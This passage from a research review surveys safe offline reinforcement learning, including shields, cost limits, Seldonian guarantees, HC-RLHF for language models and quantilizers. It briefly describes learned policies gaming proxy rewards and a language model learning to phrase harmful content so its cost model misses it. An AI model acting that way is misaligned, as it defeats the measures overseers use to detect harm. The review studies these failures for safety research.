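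- a risk limit θ that at least one action in every state can meet

The method first uses the log to estimate the probability of each transition from a state under an action, and puts an interval around each estimate. The half-width of the interval is √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ), where N is the number of times the log records that action in that state, and δ_T is the total failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. With high probability, all the true values lie inside their intervals.

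For each action, the method next finds the least favorable probabilities within the intervals. It calculates the chance of reaching a target before an unsafe state if the policy takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action only if this chance is above 1 − θ.

Finally, the method applies the shield to the baseline itself. It sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and divides the freed probability equally among the allowed actions. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline without using any blocked action. In the hard-frost example, the shield could remove the old controller's occasional choice of low, which SPIBB alone would have to copy. But the guaranteed improvement is over the shielded baseline, which may earn less reward than the original.

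With high probability, every action the shield allows leaves open some way of continuing whose risk is at most θ. The policy's own risk can still be higher than θ. Suppose θ is 20 percent, and a route offers ten shortcuts, each with a 5 percent chance of disaster. The shield allows every shortcut, because a policy that takes one and then takes no further risks has only a 5 percent chance of disaster. But a policy that takes all ten has about a 40 percent chance. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield ignores past risks, which keeps the calculation manageable.

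Strict limits also need a lot of data. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible transitions and a total failure probability of 0.1, and one action can lead straight to an unsafe state but has never done so in the log. The upper end of the interval for that transition's probability falls to 20 percent after about 124 observations of the action, to 1 percent after about 50,000, and to 1 in 10,000 after about 500 million. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods could give tighter intervals.

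The experiments tested the shield on four problems. Three were small: Wet Chicken, random environments with five traps, and a slippery frozen lake with holes. The fourth was a version of Pacman with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. The risk limit was 1 percent in Pacman and 20 percent in the other three.

With small logs, the shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. On the frozen lake with small logs, neither kind of policy reached the goal, but the shielded policies avoided the holes, while some of the unshielded ones fell in. With larger logs, the two kinds of method performed about equally well, so the shield did not prevent the methods from learning near-optimal policies.

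The results are encouraging, but the baselines chose actions at random at least half the time, and 95 percent of the time in Wet Chicken, which left the shield many bad actions to remove. A competent baseline would leave it fewer. Galesloot and colleagues also judged safety from the rewards, which are negative only in unsafe states. A negative average proves that a policy sometimes reaches such a state, but a policy with a positive average may reach one too.

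When no action met the limit, the program allowed the action that came closest and any others nearly as good. This breaks an assumption of the guarantee, and it probably happened often with small logs, where the intervals are wide. The benefit with small logs may therefore come more from a sensible ranking of the actions than from the certified limit. Larger logs narrow the intervals. In some tests, the shielded baseline's performance then fell, because the fixed limit of 20 percent allowed actions that the wider intervals had blocked.

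### Limits on average cost

Most current research on safe offline learning uses a different kind of absolute limit. Each step has a *cost* as well as a reward, such as a cost of 1 whenever a robot leaves its permitted area. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most κ. This limit doesn't depend on the baseline, so a bad baseline can't lower the standard.

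In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) subtract λ times the cost from the reward. Their algorithm trains the policy for ten small steps, chooses a new λ from five values between 0 and 5, and repeats. It favors larger values when the policy appears to exceed the cost limit. They compared it with eight other methods on eight simulated robot tasks with a strict cost limit of 5.

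Only the proposed method met the limit on all eight tasks. Two others met it on six each. Another method, which imitated only the logged runs that had stayed within the limit, met it on just one task. Copying the old policy's good runs is evidently not enough to keep the new policy within the limit.

The result for each of the eight tasks is an average over three trained policies. For a drone task, Chemingui and colleagues report a mean cost of 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, three results can produce these figures only if two policies had costs near zero and the third had a cost about twice the limit. An owner who installs one of the three could get the one that exceeds the limit. The paper's theory doesn't rule this out, because it bounds average errors for an idealized version of the algorithm and gives no high-probability guarantee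 about the policy an owner installs.

Newer methods face the same standard test. *DexDICE* (2026) learns from ten high-reward runs and ten safe runs, along with the rest of the log, and meets the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses information about the safety of individual states in training, but still reports average cost per run because that is what the benchmark measures. An average limit of 5 would allow one run in 20 to cost 100. Each trained policy in these experiments also typically gets only 20 test runs, and a policy that crashes in 1 run of 100 has an 82 percent chance of completing them without a crash.

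Some researchers therefore set the limit at zero, as in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Requiring an expected cost of exactly zero rules out even rare violations, but a log may not contain enough evidence to show that a policy meets this stricter goal. This is harder with a careful baseline, because its log may contain no violations to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses that case by giving the learner a description of the constraint along with the safe data.

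### Guarantees that need a model

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that rule out violations entirely. These methods require a model of the system and check every action against it before the system carries the action out. The model can be much simpler than the real system, but it must cover everything relevant to safety and allow for at least as much variation as really occurs. If it does, the check may reject some safe actions, but it never allows an unsafe one.

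They also offer a different fallback. When the policy proposes an action that fails the check, the system can hand over to a fail-safe controller, which engineers design for safety and verify in advance. This controller doesn't have to be the incumbent or perform well. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a simulated pendulum and a small drone, all the methods of this kind avoided violations, and replacing unsafe actions worked best on average.

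In practice, engineers often weaken the requirement to exclude accidents that other people cause and the system can't avoid. They can realistically build a good model of the boiler, because its pressure depends on a few quantities they understand well, and the fail-safe action is to shut off the burner. Frozen pipes are harder to model because they also depend on the weather, the insulation and whether someone has left a window open, and shutting off the burner would be the wrong response.

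## Can harms left out of the reward be added to the guarantee?

If the reward leaves out a harm, a new policy can cause more of it without breaking the guarantee. Suppose the heating controller can fire the boiler in two ways, A and B, and each firing counts as one run. A earns a reward of 1.00. B burns slightly less gas and earns 1.01, but once in 1,000 firings it lets exhaust fumes into a stairwell with no sensor. The fumes affect neither the reward nor the log.

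The old controller picks A and B equally often, and the log contains thousands of examples of each. Both therefore pass SPIBB's threshold, and SPIBB moves all the probability to B.

| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing B | 50% | 100% |
| Expected return | 1.005 | 1.01 |
| Fumes in the stairwell | 1 run in 2,000 | 1 run in 1,000 |

The harm doubles, yet the guarantee holds even with no slack. A larger log would only increase the statistical confidence that B has the higher return. The change would also pass the held-out test in high-confidence policy improvement, because that test measures only the return.

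The owner could install a sensor and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it detects fumes. They could also leave the reward alone and ask for a separate guarantee about fumes.

### A separate guarantee for each harm

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues argue for separate guarantees. They criticize three earlier methods: high-confidence policy improvement (which Thomas helped create), the robust method of Petrik and colleagues, and SPIBB. They say each can guard only against a fall in the primary objective, which makes it unsuitable when the behavior to avoid doesn't align perfectly with that objective.

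Their alternative lets the user state one or more measures of harm, g₁, g₂ and so on. Each is a number that is above zero when a policy is unacceptable. An algorithm is *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if the policy π it returns satisfies

Pr( gᵢ(π) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

for every measure gᵢ. As in SPI, the probability is over possible logs. Subject to these constraints, the algorithm tries to do well on the ordinary objective. If it can't find a policy that meets them, it returns "No Solution Found".

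In their reinforcement learning version, the user scores each run for harm, for example 1 if there were fumes and 0 if there were none. The measure is then

g(π) = (average harm under π) − (average harm under the baseline)

Always choosing B gives 0.001 − 0.0005 = 0.0005, which is above zero, so B is unacceptable. SPI is the special case in which the harm score is the negative of the return.

The user has to recognize harm in a log but doesn't need to know which policies cause it. UMass' *AI Safety* page points out that nobody can be expected to know which connections in a large neural network would make a robot hurt someone. But many people could look through a log and mark the runs in which someone got hurt.

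The owner could instead penalize fumes in the reward, but would have to choose a large enough penalty. A penalty of 5 points would still leave B ahead, because B's average falls below A's only if the penalty exceeds 10. Thomas and colleagues add that even a well-chosen penalty doesn't prevent harm, because an algorithm learning from limited data can return a policy that does worse than the old one on the reward the algorithm is designed to maximize.

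### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. A program called a bolus calculator tells the patient how much insulin to inject before each meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrates in the meal) / CR

CF and CR are settings that doctors must tune for each person. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, while too large a dose can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death.

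The simulated doctor proposed a range for each setting. The initial policy drew a new pair of settings at random from these ranges every day, and each day counted as one run. The algorithm could then switch to any of 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. The reward penalized blood sugar above or below the target, and penalized low values twice as heavily as high ones. The constraint was that the average penalty for low values must not get worse, with a failure probability of 0.05.

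Because there were only 27 candidates, the algorithm didn't need to split the log. It tested them all on the same data and divided the failure probability among the tests. It used Student's t-test, so its guarantee is approximate. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms "quasi-Seldonian".

They compared the Seldonian algorithm with a standard method that picked the candidate with the highest estimated return. In 200 trials, the standard method often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though the reward penalized it, while the Seldonian algorithm never made it worse. The Seldonian algorithm found improvements in some trials with one month of data and in every trial with about five months. The constraint caused little delay, since the algorithm began to return new policies frequently at about 75 days of data, around when the standard method became safe in roughly 95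 percent of trials.

This is good evidence that a separate constraint can work with a realistic amount of data. But low blood sugar was already in the reward, and the simulator recorded it every minute, so the experiment didn't test a harm that was missing from the reward or hard to observe. When Thomas and colleagues counted only the time below a fixed danger level, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most readings then added nothing to the harm score.

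Fumes in the stairwell would be much harder to add to the guarantee. Suppose the owner installs a sensor and logs 1,000 firings under the old controller. About 61 percent of such logs would contain no incident. The harm estimates for A and B would then both be zero, with no variation, so the t-test would have no margin of error and B would pass. The algorithm would therefore fail in about 61 percent of cases instead of 5 percent, and it would need a log of about 6,000 firings to bring the failure rate down to 5 percent.

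A bound that assumes nothing about the distribution avoids this mistake, because its margin stays above zero even when the log contains no incidents. But it needs more data. In a simulated hiring problem with a fairness constraint, Thomas and colleagues' strict algorithm needed data on about 300,000 past applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the version based on the t-test needed about 10,000.

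Under the insulin constraint, the new policies often increased another harm, the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. The researchers acknowledge that this is undesirable but note that they hadn't told the algorithm to avoid it. In 32 further trials they constrained high blood sugar instead, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" every time. For this patient and these ranges, any change that reduced one problem made the other worse, so a user who constrained both would have had to keep the doctor's original settings. When the doctor's ranges were wider and worse, the algorithm reduced both problems.

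The constraint is also relative to the initial policy, like the ordinary SPI guarantee. Under the doctor's original ranges, the patient had low blood sugar about 1 percent of the time, or 15 minutes a day, and a new policy could meet the constraint without reducing this. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that if the initial policy causes frequent low blood sugar, their constraint may only require a new policy to improve on it. The general framework also allows absolute limits like those in the previous section, if the user defines g as average harm minus a fixed number.

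### Several objectives at once

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the no-worse-than-baseline guarantee to any number of rewards, with each harm entered as a negative reward. With ρₖ for the expected return on reward k, the guarantee is

Pr( ρₖ(π) ≥ ρₖ(π₀) − ζ for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user also gives each reward a weight, and the method maximizes the weighted sum. If the constraint applied only to that sum, a large gain in one reward could offset a loss in another. With a separate constraint on each reward, a badly chosen weight can't cause a loss greater than the slack allows.

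The method keeps Soft-SPIBB's budget for policy changes. It also requires that, in each state and for every reward, the new policy's choices are estimated to be at least as good on average as the baseline's.

In the boiler example, this rule would prevent any change once the log included fumes. Choosing B more often would increase the fumes, and choosing A more often would reduce the return. If the estimates were accurate, the method would keep the old controller however much weight the owner gave to fumes, and fumes would still occur in 1 run in 2,000. The owner might be willing to give up 0.005 points per run to eliminate them, but this rule doesn't allow that. Thomas and colleagues' framework does, because it constrains only the harms that the user names. It could switch to A if the owner included fumes in the objective.

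Adding constraints requires little extra data. Satija and colleagues also adapted high-confidence policy improvement, dividing the failure probability equally among the rewards. With ten rewards and a total failure probability of 0.05, each test is allowed 0.005 and needs about 1.6 times as many runs to be as precise as a single test at 0.05. Finding a policy that improves on the baseline without doing worse on any of the ten rewards may be harder than collecting the extra data.

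The researchers first tested the methods on 100 random grids, where one reward encouraged reaching a goal quickly and the other penalized time spent in pits. Ordinary learning on the weighted sum of the two rewards often did worse than the baseline on at least one of them, regardless of the log's size. Both constrained methods kept the average failure rate below the intended 10 percent, except when the limit on policy changes was very loose.

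The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Its slack is εv_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible expected return. With γ = 0.99 and ε at least 0.01, as in the grid experiments, the slack is at least v_max, so the guarantee allows a new policy to spend all its time in pits. The proof also relies on the first Soft-SPIBB theorem, which depends on a step that Scholl and colleagues later found no way to justify.

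A second test used hospital records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The policy chose among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. One reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The other subtracted 10 points whenever the policy chose a treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in the same state. The table shows estimates from the records of patients left out of training.

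| Policy | Maximizes | Survival score (higher is better) | Penalty for rare treatments (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary learning | Survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | Survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary learning | Both rewards equally | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | Both rewards equally | 86.8 | 2.5 |

When survival was the only goal, ordinary learning appeared to save many more patients, but it did so by using treatments that doctors had rarely tried, for which the survival estimates are least reliable. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states, but the learned policy recommended them in 562 of those, often in large doses. The constrained method avoided this but improved little on the doctors' policy. The estimates in the last row suggest that a policy much better than the doctors' on both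 measures was available, but the constrained method didn't find it when given weight only on survival. The constraints only limited the damage from a poor choice of weights.

Rarity is also only a rough sign of harm, and removing rare treatments can make the learned policy worse. When Satija and colleagues deleted every treatment that appeared fewer than 100 times in a state, the survival score from ordinary learning fell to 11.3, far below the doctors' score. Keeping those records and penalizing the rare treatments separately gave a score of 86.8.

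### Language models and learned measures of harm

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian framework to language models. No instrument can detect harm in a chatbot's answer the way a sensor detects fumes, so they learn a measure of harm from people's judgments. The policy is the language model, the state is a user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and each run is one prompt and one response.

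In HC-RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and judge which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. One neural network, the *reward model*, learns to score helpfulness from these judgments, and another, the *cost model*, learns to score harm. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, also scored helpfulness and harm separately, and trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit.

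HC-RLHF adds a held-out test of the kind used in high-confidence policy improvement. It sets aside some prompts and trains the language model on the rest, with a stricter cost limit so that the model is likely to pass. The trained model then answers the prompts in the test set, and the cost model scores the answers. The language model passes if

(average cost) + t × s/√m

is at or below the limit, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of test prompts, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that depends on δ.

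Chittepu and colleagues tried this on three small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With the smallest model, 1,000 training prompts and an allowed failure probability of 10 percent, all 30 trials produced a model that passed the test and met the limit on a larger set of prompts. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 9.5 percent, just under the 10 percent allowed. But the trials resampled the same pool of data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

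GPT-4, an OpenAI model, also compared responses to 100 new prompts from one of the 3-billion-parameter models. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases, equally harmful in 25 and more harmful in 29. It also found HC-RLHF's responses more helpful overall. This suggests that training under the stricter limit helps, although Safe RLHF's response to any given prompt may still be less harmful.

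The proof treats "No Solution Found" as safe by definition. This is reasonable in the insulin experiment, because keeping the doctor's settings can't make low blood sugar worse than it already was. HC-RLHF instead uses an absolute limit, which its fallback may exceed. Chittepu and colleagues leave the choice of fallback to the user, who might go back to an earlier version of the model. In 85 of 100 comparisons by GPT-4, HC-RLHF's response was rated less harmful than that of the model before this training. A user who went back to that model after a failed test would probably be choosing the more harmful one.

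The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts will be the same after deployment as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection, or send them more often. The limit also applies only to the average harm score, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that limiting the harm score of each response is hard because the limit would have to hold for every possible response. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes an intermediate requirement, that the new model exceed any given harm score no more often than a reference model does.

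### What do the harm scores measure?

HC-RLHF's certificate applies to the cost model's scores. The failure probability covers the chance that the test prompts were unrepresentative, but not the chance that the cost model is wrong about which answers are harmful. Even the 30 trials used the cost model to decide whether each policy was safe.

The limit of zero is hard to interpret. Let C(x, y) be the harm score for response y to prompt x. HC-RLHF trains the cost model to predict people's judgments by assuming that

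Pr( people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂ ) = σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. If two answers to a prompt score −3 and −1, scores of 2 and 4 would fit the judgments equally well. The first pair is below the limit of zero and the second is above it. Training does settle on particular numbers, but people's comparisons don't determine where zero falls. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave them out.

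A no-worse-than-baseline test would avoid this problem. If the old and new models answer the same prompts, adding any number to all the scores for one prompt changes both averages equally, so the difference between them stays the same. "No more harmful on average than the old model" is therefore meaningful, unlike "average cost below zero", provided the cost model ranks answers sensibly.

A learned cost model may not always measure harm accurately. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to words rather than meaning. It gave an unsafe rating to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. It gave the same rating to a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous". Harmful answers that avoid such words can pass as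 safe.

They also showed that Safe RLHF's extra training terms don't reliably keep zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Five answers to one prompt give five safe-or-unsafe labels but ten pairwise comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero merely because other safe answers are safer.

Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on safe and unsafe labels alone, and it matched human judgments about 92 percent of the time. That is a clear improvement, but it may not be enough for rare harms. If a scorer with this accuracy classified 4,000 answers, 40 of them harmful, it would misclassify about 320, and those could include all 40 harmful answers.

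Training can make the problem worse, because a language model trained to keep its cost scores low may learn to phrase harmful content in ways that the cost model misses. Testing on held-out prompts protects against overfitting to the training prompts, but it doesn't reveal this failure because the same cost model scores the answers.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites this kind of exploitation as a reason to avoid learned reward models. Its method estimates each training update directly from people's judgments and aims to keep every policy used during training within the harm limits. But those judgments are only noisy yes-or-no answers, and errors matter more as the policy approaches a limit.

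A simpler safeguard is to have people judge a random sample of the final model's answers. If they find no harm in 300 answers, the owner can be 95 percent confident that they would judge fewer than 1 percent of such answers harmful. This check relies on the judges instead of the cost model. Judges also make errors, but the language model has had less opportunity to exploit theirs. They can still miss harm that isn't visible in the text, such as medical advice that sounds sensible but is wrong for a particular patient.

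### Harms nobody has considered

Since 2019, researchers have extended the Seldonian approach to changing environments, populations that differ from the training data and corrupted records, and have produced machine-checked proofs of the guarantees, according to UMass' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* page. This work makes the guarantee more dependable for the harms that a user specifies.

Thomas and colleagues state a more basic limit at the start of their *Science* article, which is that their framework does not address the problem of "avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered". Multi-objective SPIBB and HC-RLHF have the same limit because they need a reward or a set of human judgments for each kind of harm.

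How much this matters in practice depends partly on what the log contains. The insulin simulator recorded blood sugar every minute, so once the researchers saw that high blood sugar had increased, they could define a new harm measure using the kinds of data already being recorded. A detailed log lets a user correct such an oversight, though perhaps only after the new policy has done some harm.

The boiler's log contains no data on fumes, so no harm measure computed from the log can detect them. The owner would first have to suspect that the boiler could leak fumes, then install a sensor and start a new log.

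## Does staying close to the old policy limit harms nobody measured?

People have lived with the old policy's side effects, including any nobody wrote down. Suppose the heating controller has run for ten winters. If it had often made people ill or flooded the basement, someone would probably have noticed, even though the log holds only temperatures and boiler settings. A new controller that makes nearly the same decisions should have nearly the same side effects, and the owner doesn't have to list them in advance.

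The strongest case for safe policy improvement as a cautious way to change behavior is that staying close to the old policy gives some protection against harms nobody has thought of. Methods that need a separate reward or constraint for each harm can't do this. Even the need for data helps, because a certified method that finds too little evidence returns the old policy, which leaves the unmeasured harms as they were.

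But the argument requires the new policy to be close to the old one, and the guarantee is only about return.

### Return and closeness

High-confidence policy improvement tests only return. A controller that does the opposite of the old one in every state passes if the lower bound on its return is high enough. With a small log, the test favors nearby policies, because a distant policy's importance weights vary too much for the test to certify it. This effect weakens as the log grows. In Mountain Car, the algorithm eventually reached an optimal policy, regardless of its distance from the initial one.

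SPIBB restricts only the rarely seen actions. In the four-action example of Laroche and colleagues, the probability of a common action dropped from 40 percent to zero. *Total variation*, the usual measure of such a change, is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. It is 0.4 in this example and can be close to 1 in a state where every action is common.

Soft-SPIBB limits how much the policy can change in every state, but the limit loosens as observations accumulate. This makes sense if the only danger is a wrong estimate of the return, because more data improve the estimate. But more data on temperature and gas use don't make fumes any less likely, so they are no reason to loosen a limit meant to contain unmeasured harms.

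In *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus propose a limit that stays fixed. Each action's probability must remain between two multiples of its probability under the baseline, such as 0.5 and 1.5. They designed the limit to contain estimation errors, which are largest for actions the baseline seldom takes, but an owner could keep it for other reasons.

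### What closeness guarantees about any harm

Suppose the total variation between the two policies is at most ε in every state, and a run has H decisions. Imagine both controllers facing the same day, with the same weather and, as far as possible, the same random draws. As long as they have behaved identically so far, they are in the same state, and the shared draws let them choose the same action with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The chance that they ever part is then at most Hε. If they never part, they cause the same harms, so for any harm

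Pr(harm under π) ≤ Pr(harm under π₀) + Hε

With 100 decisions and ε = 0.0001, the chance of a harm rises by at most one percentage point. With ε = 0.01, the bound Hε is 1, so it rules out no increase. The exact limit, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, still allows a rise of about 63 percentage points.

Even an increase of one percentage point is large for a rare harm. If fumes occur in 1 run in 2,000 under the old controller, the bound allows 1 run in 95 under the new one. The same reasoning limits the benefit, because the expected return can rise by at most Hε times the range of possible returns. An owner who sets ε = 0.0001 gives up any gain above 1 percent of that range.

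A limit on ratios suits rare harms better. The probability of a harm is the sum of the probabilities of the runs in which it happens, so if no run is more than 1/q times as likely under the new policy as under the old, neither is the harm. With 1/q = 2, if the old policy produces fumes in 1 run in 2,000, the new one produces them in at most 1 in 1,000. A harm that has zero probability under the old policy also has zero probability under the new one.

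These ratios multiply over a run, however. If each decision may raise an action's probability by a factor of 1.5, ten decisions can make a sequence of actions 58 times as likely. To keep that factor to 2 over the heating controller's 96 daily decisions, no action's probability could rise by more than about 0.7 percent of its value at each decision. The theorem behind *Deep SPI* limits the rise to about 1 percent at γ = 0.99, so any harm could become at most 2.6 times as likely over such a day, but the practical algorithm doesn't enforce this limit.

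### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits the ratio directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as what a human would probably do, ranks the actions by expected reward, and chooses at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.1, each action is at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected amount of any unmeasured harm is also at most ten times as large. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected value of the stated reward.

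In the heating example, the owner could have the old controller generate 1,000 plans for tomorrow, score them with a model of the building, and pick one at random from the best 100. Because each plan covers a whole day, the factor of ten applies to the day as a whole. If the controller instead quantilized ten decisions separately, the limit would be a factor of 10¹⁰. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

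The harm can be as large as the bound allows. In the boiler example, always choosing method B amounts to quantilizing with q = ½, and it doubles the fumes.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when the guarantee applies. If unmeasured effects are never beneficial, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average stated reward minus k/q, where k is the average unmeasured cost of the base distribution. A weaker version holds if the effects can be beneficial up to some limit. Without such a limit, k can be low because large harms and large benefits cancel out. Suppose a doctor's unrecorded habits save one patient and kill another in every thousand. The average unmeasured cost in lives is zero, but a new policy could keep the fatal habit and drop the life-saving one. Carey proves that without that limit, only exact imitation has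 a guaranteed minimum performance. The limit on how much likelier each separate harm can become still holds.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately poor rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned unintended points. The quantilizers imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true goal in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopper game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

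Some of this may be due to scarce data, since the best 1 percent of the 3,835 hopper demonstrations is only 38 runs. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful, a problem more data wouldn't fix. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 gives access to better plans, but it also raises the limit on expected harm from ten times the base model's to a hundred times. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings, according to the essay.

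Despite the tradeoff, a known limit on the danger is valuable. If the old controller causes some harm once in a million days, an owner might gladly accept ten times that risk for a much better controller. But nobody knows the old rate of a harm that nobody measured. Ten winters (1,800 days) without an obvious disaster show, with 95 percent confidence, only that disasters happen on fewer than about 1 day in 600. Limiting the new controller to ten times the old rate would then guarantee only that it causes disasters on fewer than about 1 day in 60.

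### When the reward is an imperfect guide

These limits require no assumption about how the harm relates to the reward. With such an assumption, staying close to the old policy can support the stronger conclusion that the new policy is a true improvement.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, distinguish the *proxy reward*, which the algorithm maximizes, from the *true reward*, which includes everything the owner cares about. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation r above zero across the states and actions that the old policy visits. They measure how close the new policy is to the old one by the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* between their visits. This is the average, over the new policy's visits, of its share of visits to each state-action pair divided by the old policy's share, minus 1. If the old policy chose B half the time and the new one always chooses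 it, χ² is 2 − 1 = 1.

Their theorem, with both gains in standard deviations of the respective reward under the old policy, is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) )

The square root term is the most that the proxy gain could be inflated by spurious improvement. If r is 1, the term is zero and none of the gain is spurious. As r falls or the new policy moves further from the old one, more of the gain may come from the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward.

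Suppose the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 1. With a correlation of r = 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.07. With r = 0.8, it allows a loss of up to 0.125. Most designers of reward functions would be happy with a correlation of 0.8, so guaranteeing a gain takes a very good proxy or a very small change in policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some problems no policy has a positive bound even though a better policy exists, so the cautious choice is to keep the old policy.

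Nobody can calculate r for an unmeasured harm. An estimate from ordinary days could look excellent because the sample contains no disaster. In the boiler example, if fumes subtract more than 10 points from the true reward, B's average true reward is lower than A's, the correlation is −1, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Bounding the χ² divergence limits harm without any assumption about r. If p₀ is the share of the old policy's visits that are harmful, the new policy's share can exceed it by at most √(χ²p₀(1 − p₀)). With χ² = 1, the harmful share can rise from 1 visit in 2,000 to 1 in 44.

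A similar quantity appears in Sarafian and colleagues' analysis of estimation errors, where the risk from a noisy log grows with (π − π₀)²/π₀. Summed over the actions in a state, this is the χ² divergence between the two policies' choices. The same kind of distance therefore controls both estimation errors and reward errors. Only estimation errors shrink as the log grows, so a method built to handle noise eventually allows changes that a faulty reward makes dangerous.

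### Small changes in policy, large changes in the world

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how close two policies are by comparing the states they reach. They prove that for almost any penalty on differences in action probabilities, there is a problem in which the penalized score rises while the true reward falls. The problem contains an irreversible step, which the old policy takes with a probability of 1 percent at each decision and the new one with 2 percent. The two policies have almost identical action probabilities in every state, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time spent after the step rather than before it rises from 50 to 67 percent.

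This agrees with the earlier bound. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon H of about 100 decisions, so Hε is already about 1 when ε = 0.01.

A penalty on the average difference between policies can miss even more. Suppose the new heating controller matches the old one except in one state, a severe frost that occurs once a winter, when it turns the boiler off and the pipes burst. This changes only 1 decision in 17,280. Conversely, a controller that alternates between medium and off where the old one chose low may differ at every decision but keep the rooms just as warm. Distance between policies is therefore only a rough guide to the effect on the building. Comparing the states each policy visits would catch a change in room temperature, but not effects on things the state doesn't record.

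Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two types of limit in five simulated problems. In one, a controller gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the old policy's choices, but the patients' blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. In the traffic problem, the proxy is average speed, and an unrestricted policy raises it by having cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely. The table shows the true reward in each problem. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

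| Problem | Old policy | Proxy reward, no limit | KL limit on choices | χ² limit on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
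| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

(The fourth column uses KL divergence, which the part on language models explains. For a language model giving single responses, limiting choices and limiting visits amount to the same thing.)

Without a limit, every policy did far worse than the one it replaced. Either limit prevented most of the damage, and the limit on visits also allowed a worthwhile improvement in most problems. This is the best experimental evidence that staying close to the old policy protects against a faulty reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the setting that scored best on the true reward. An owner who doesn't know the true reward has to guess how strict the limit should be.

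### Staying within the log

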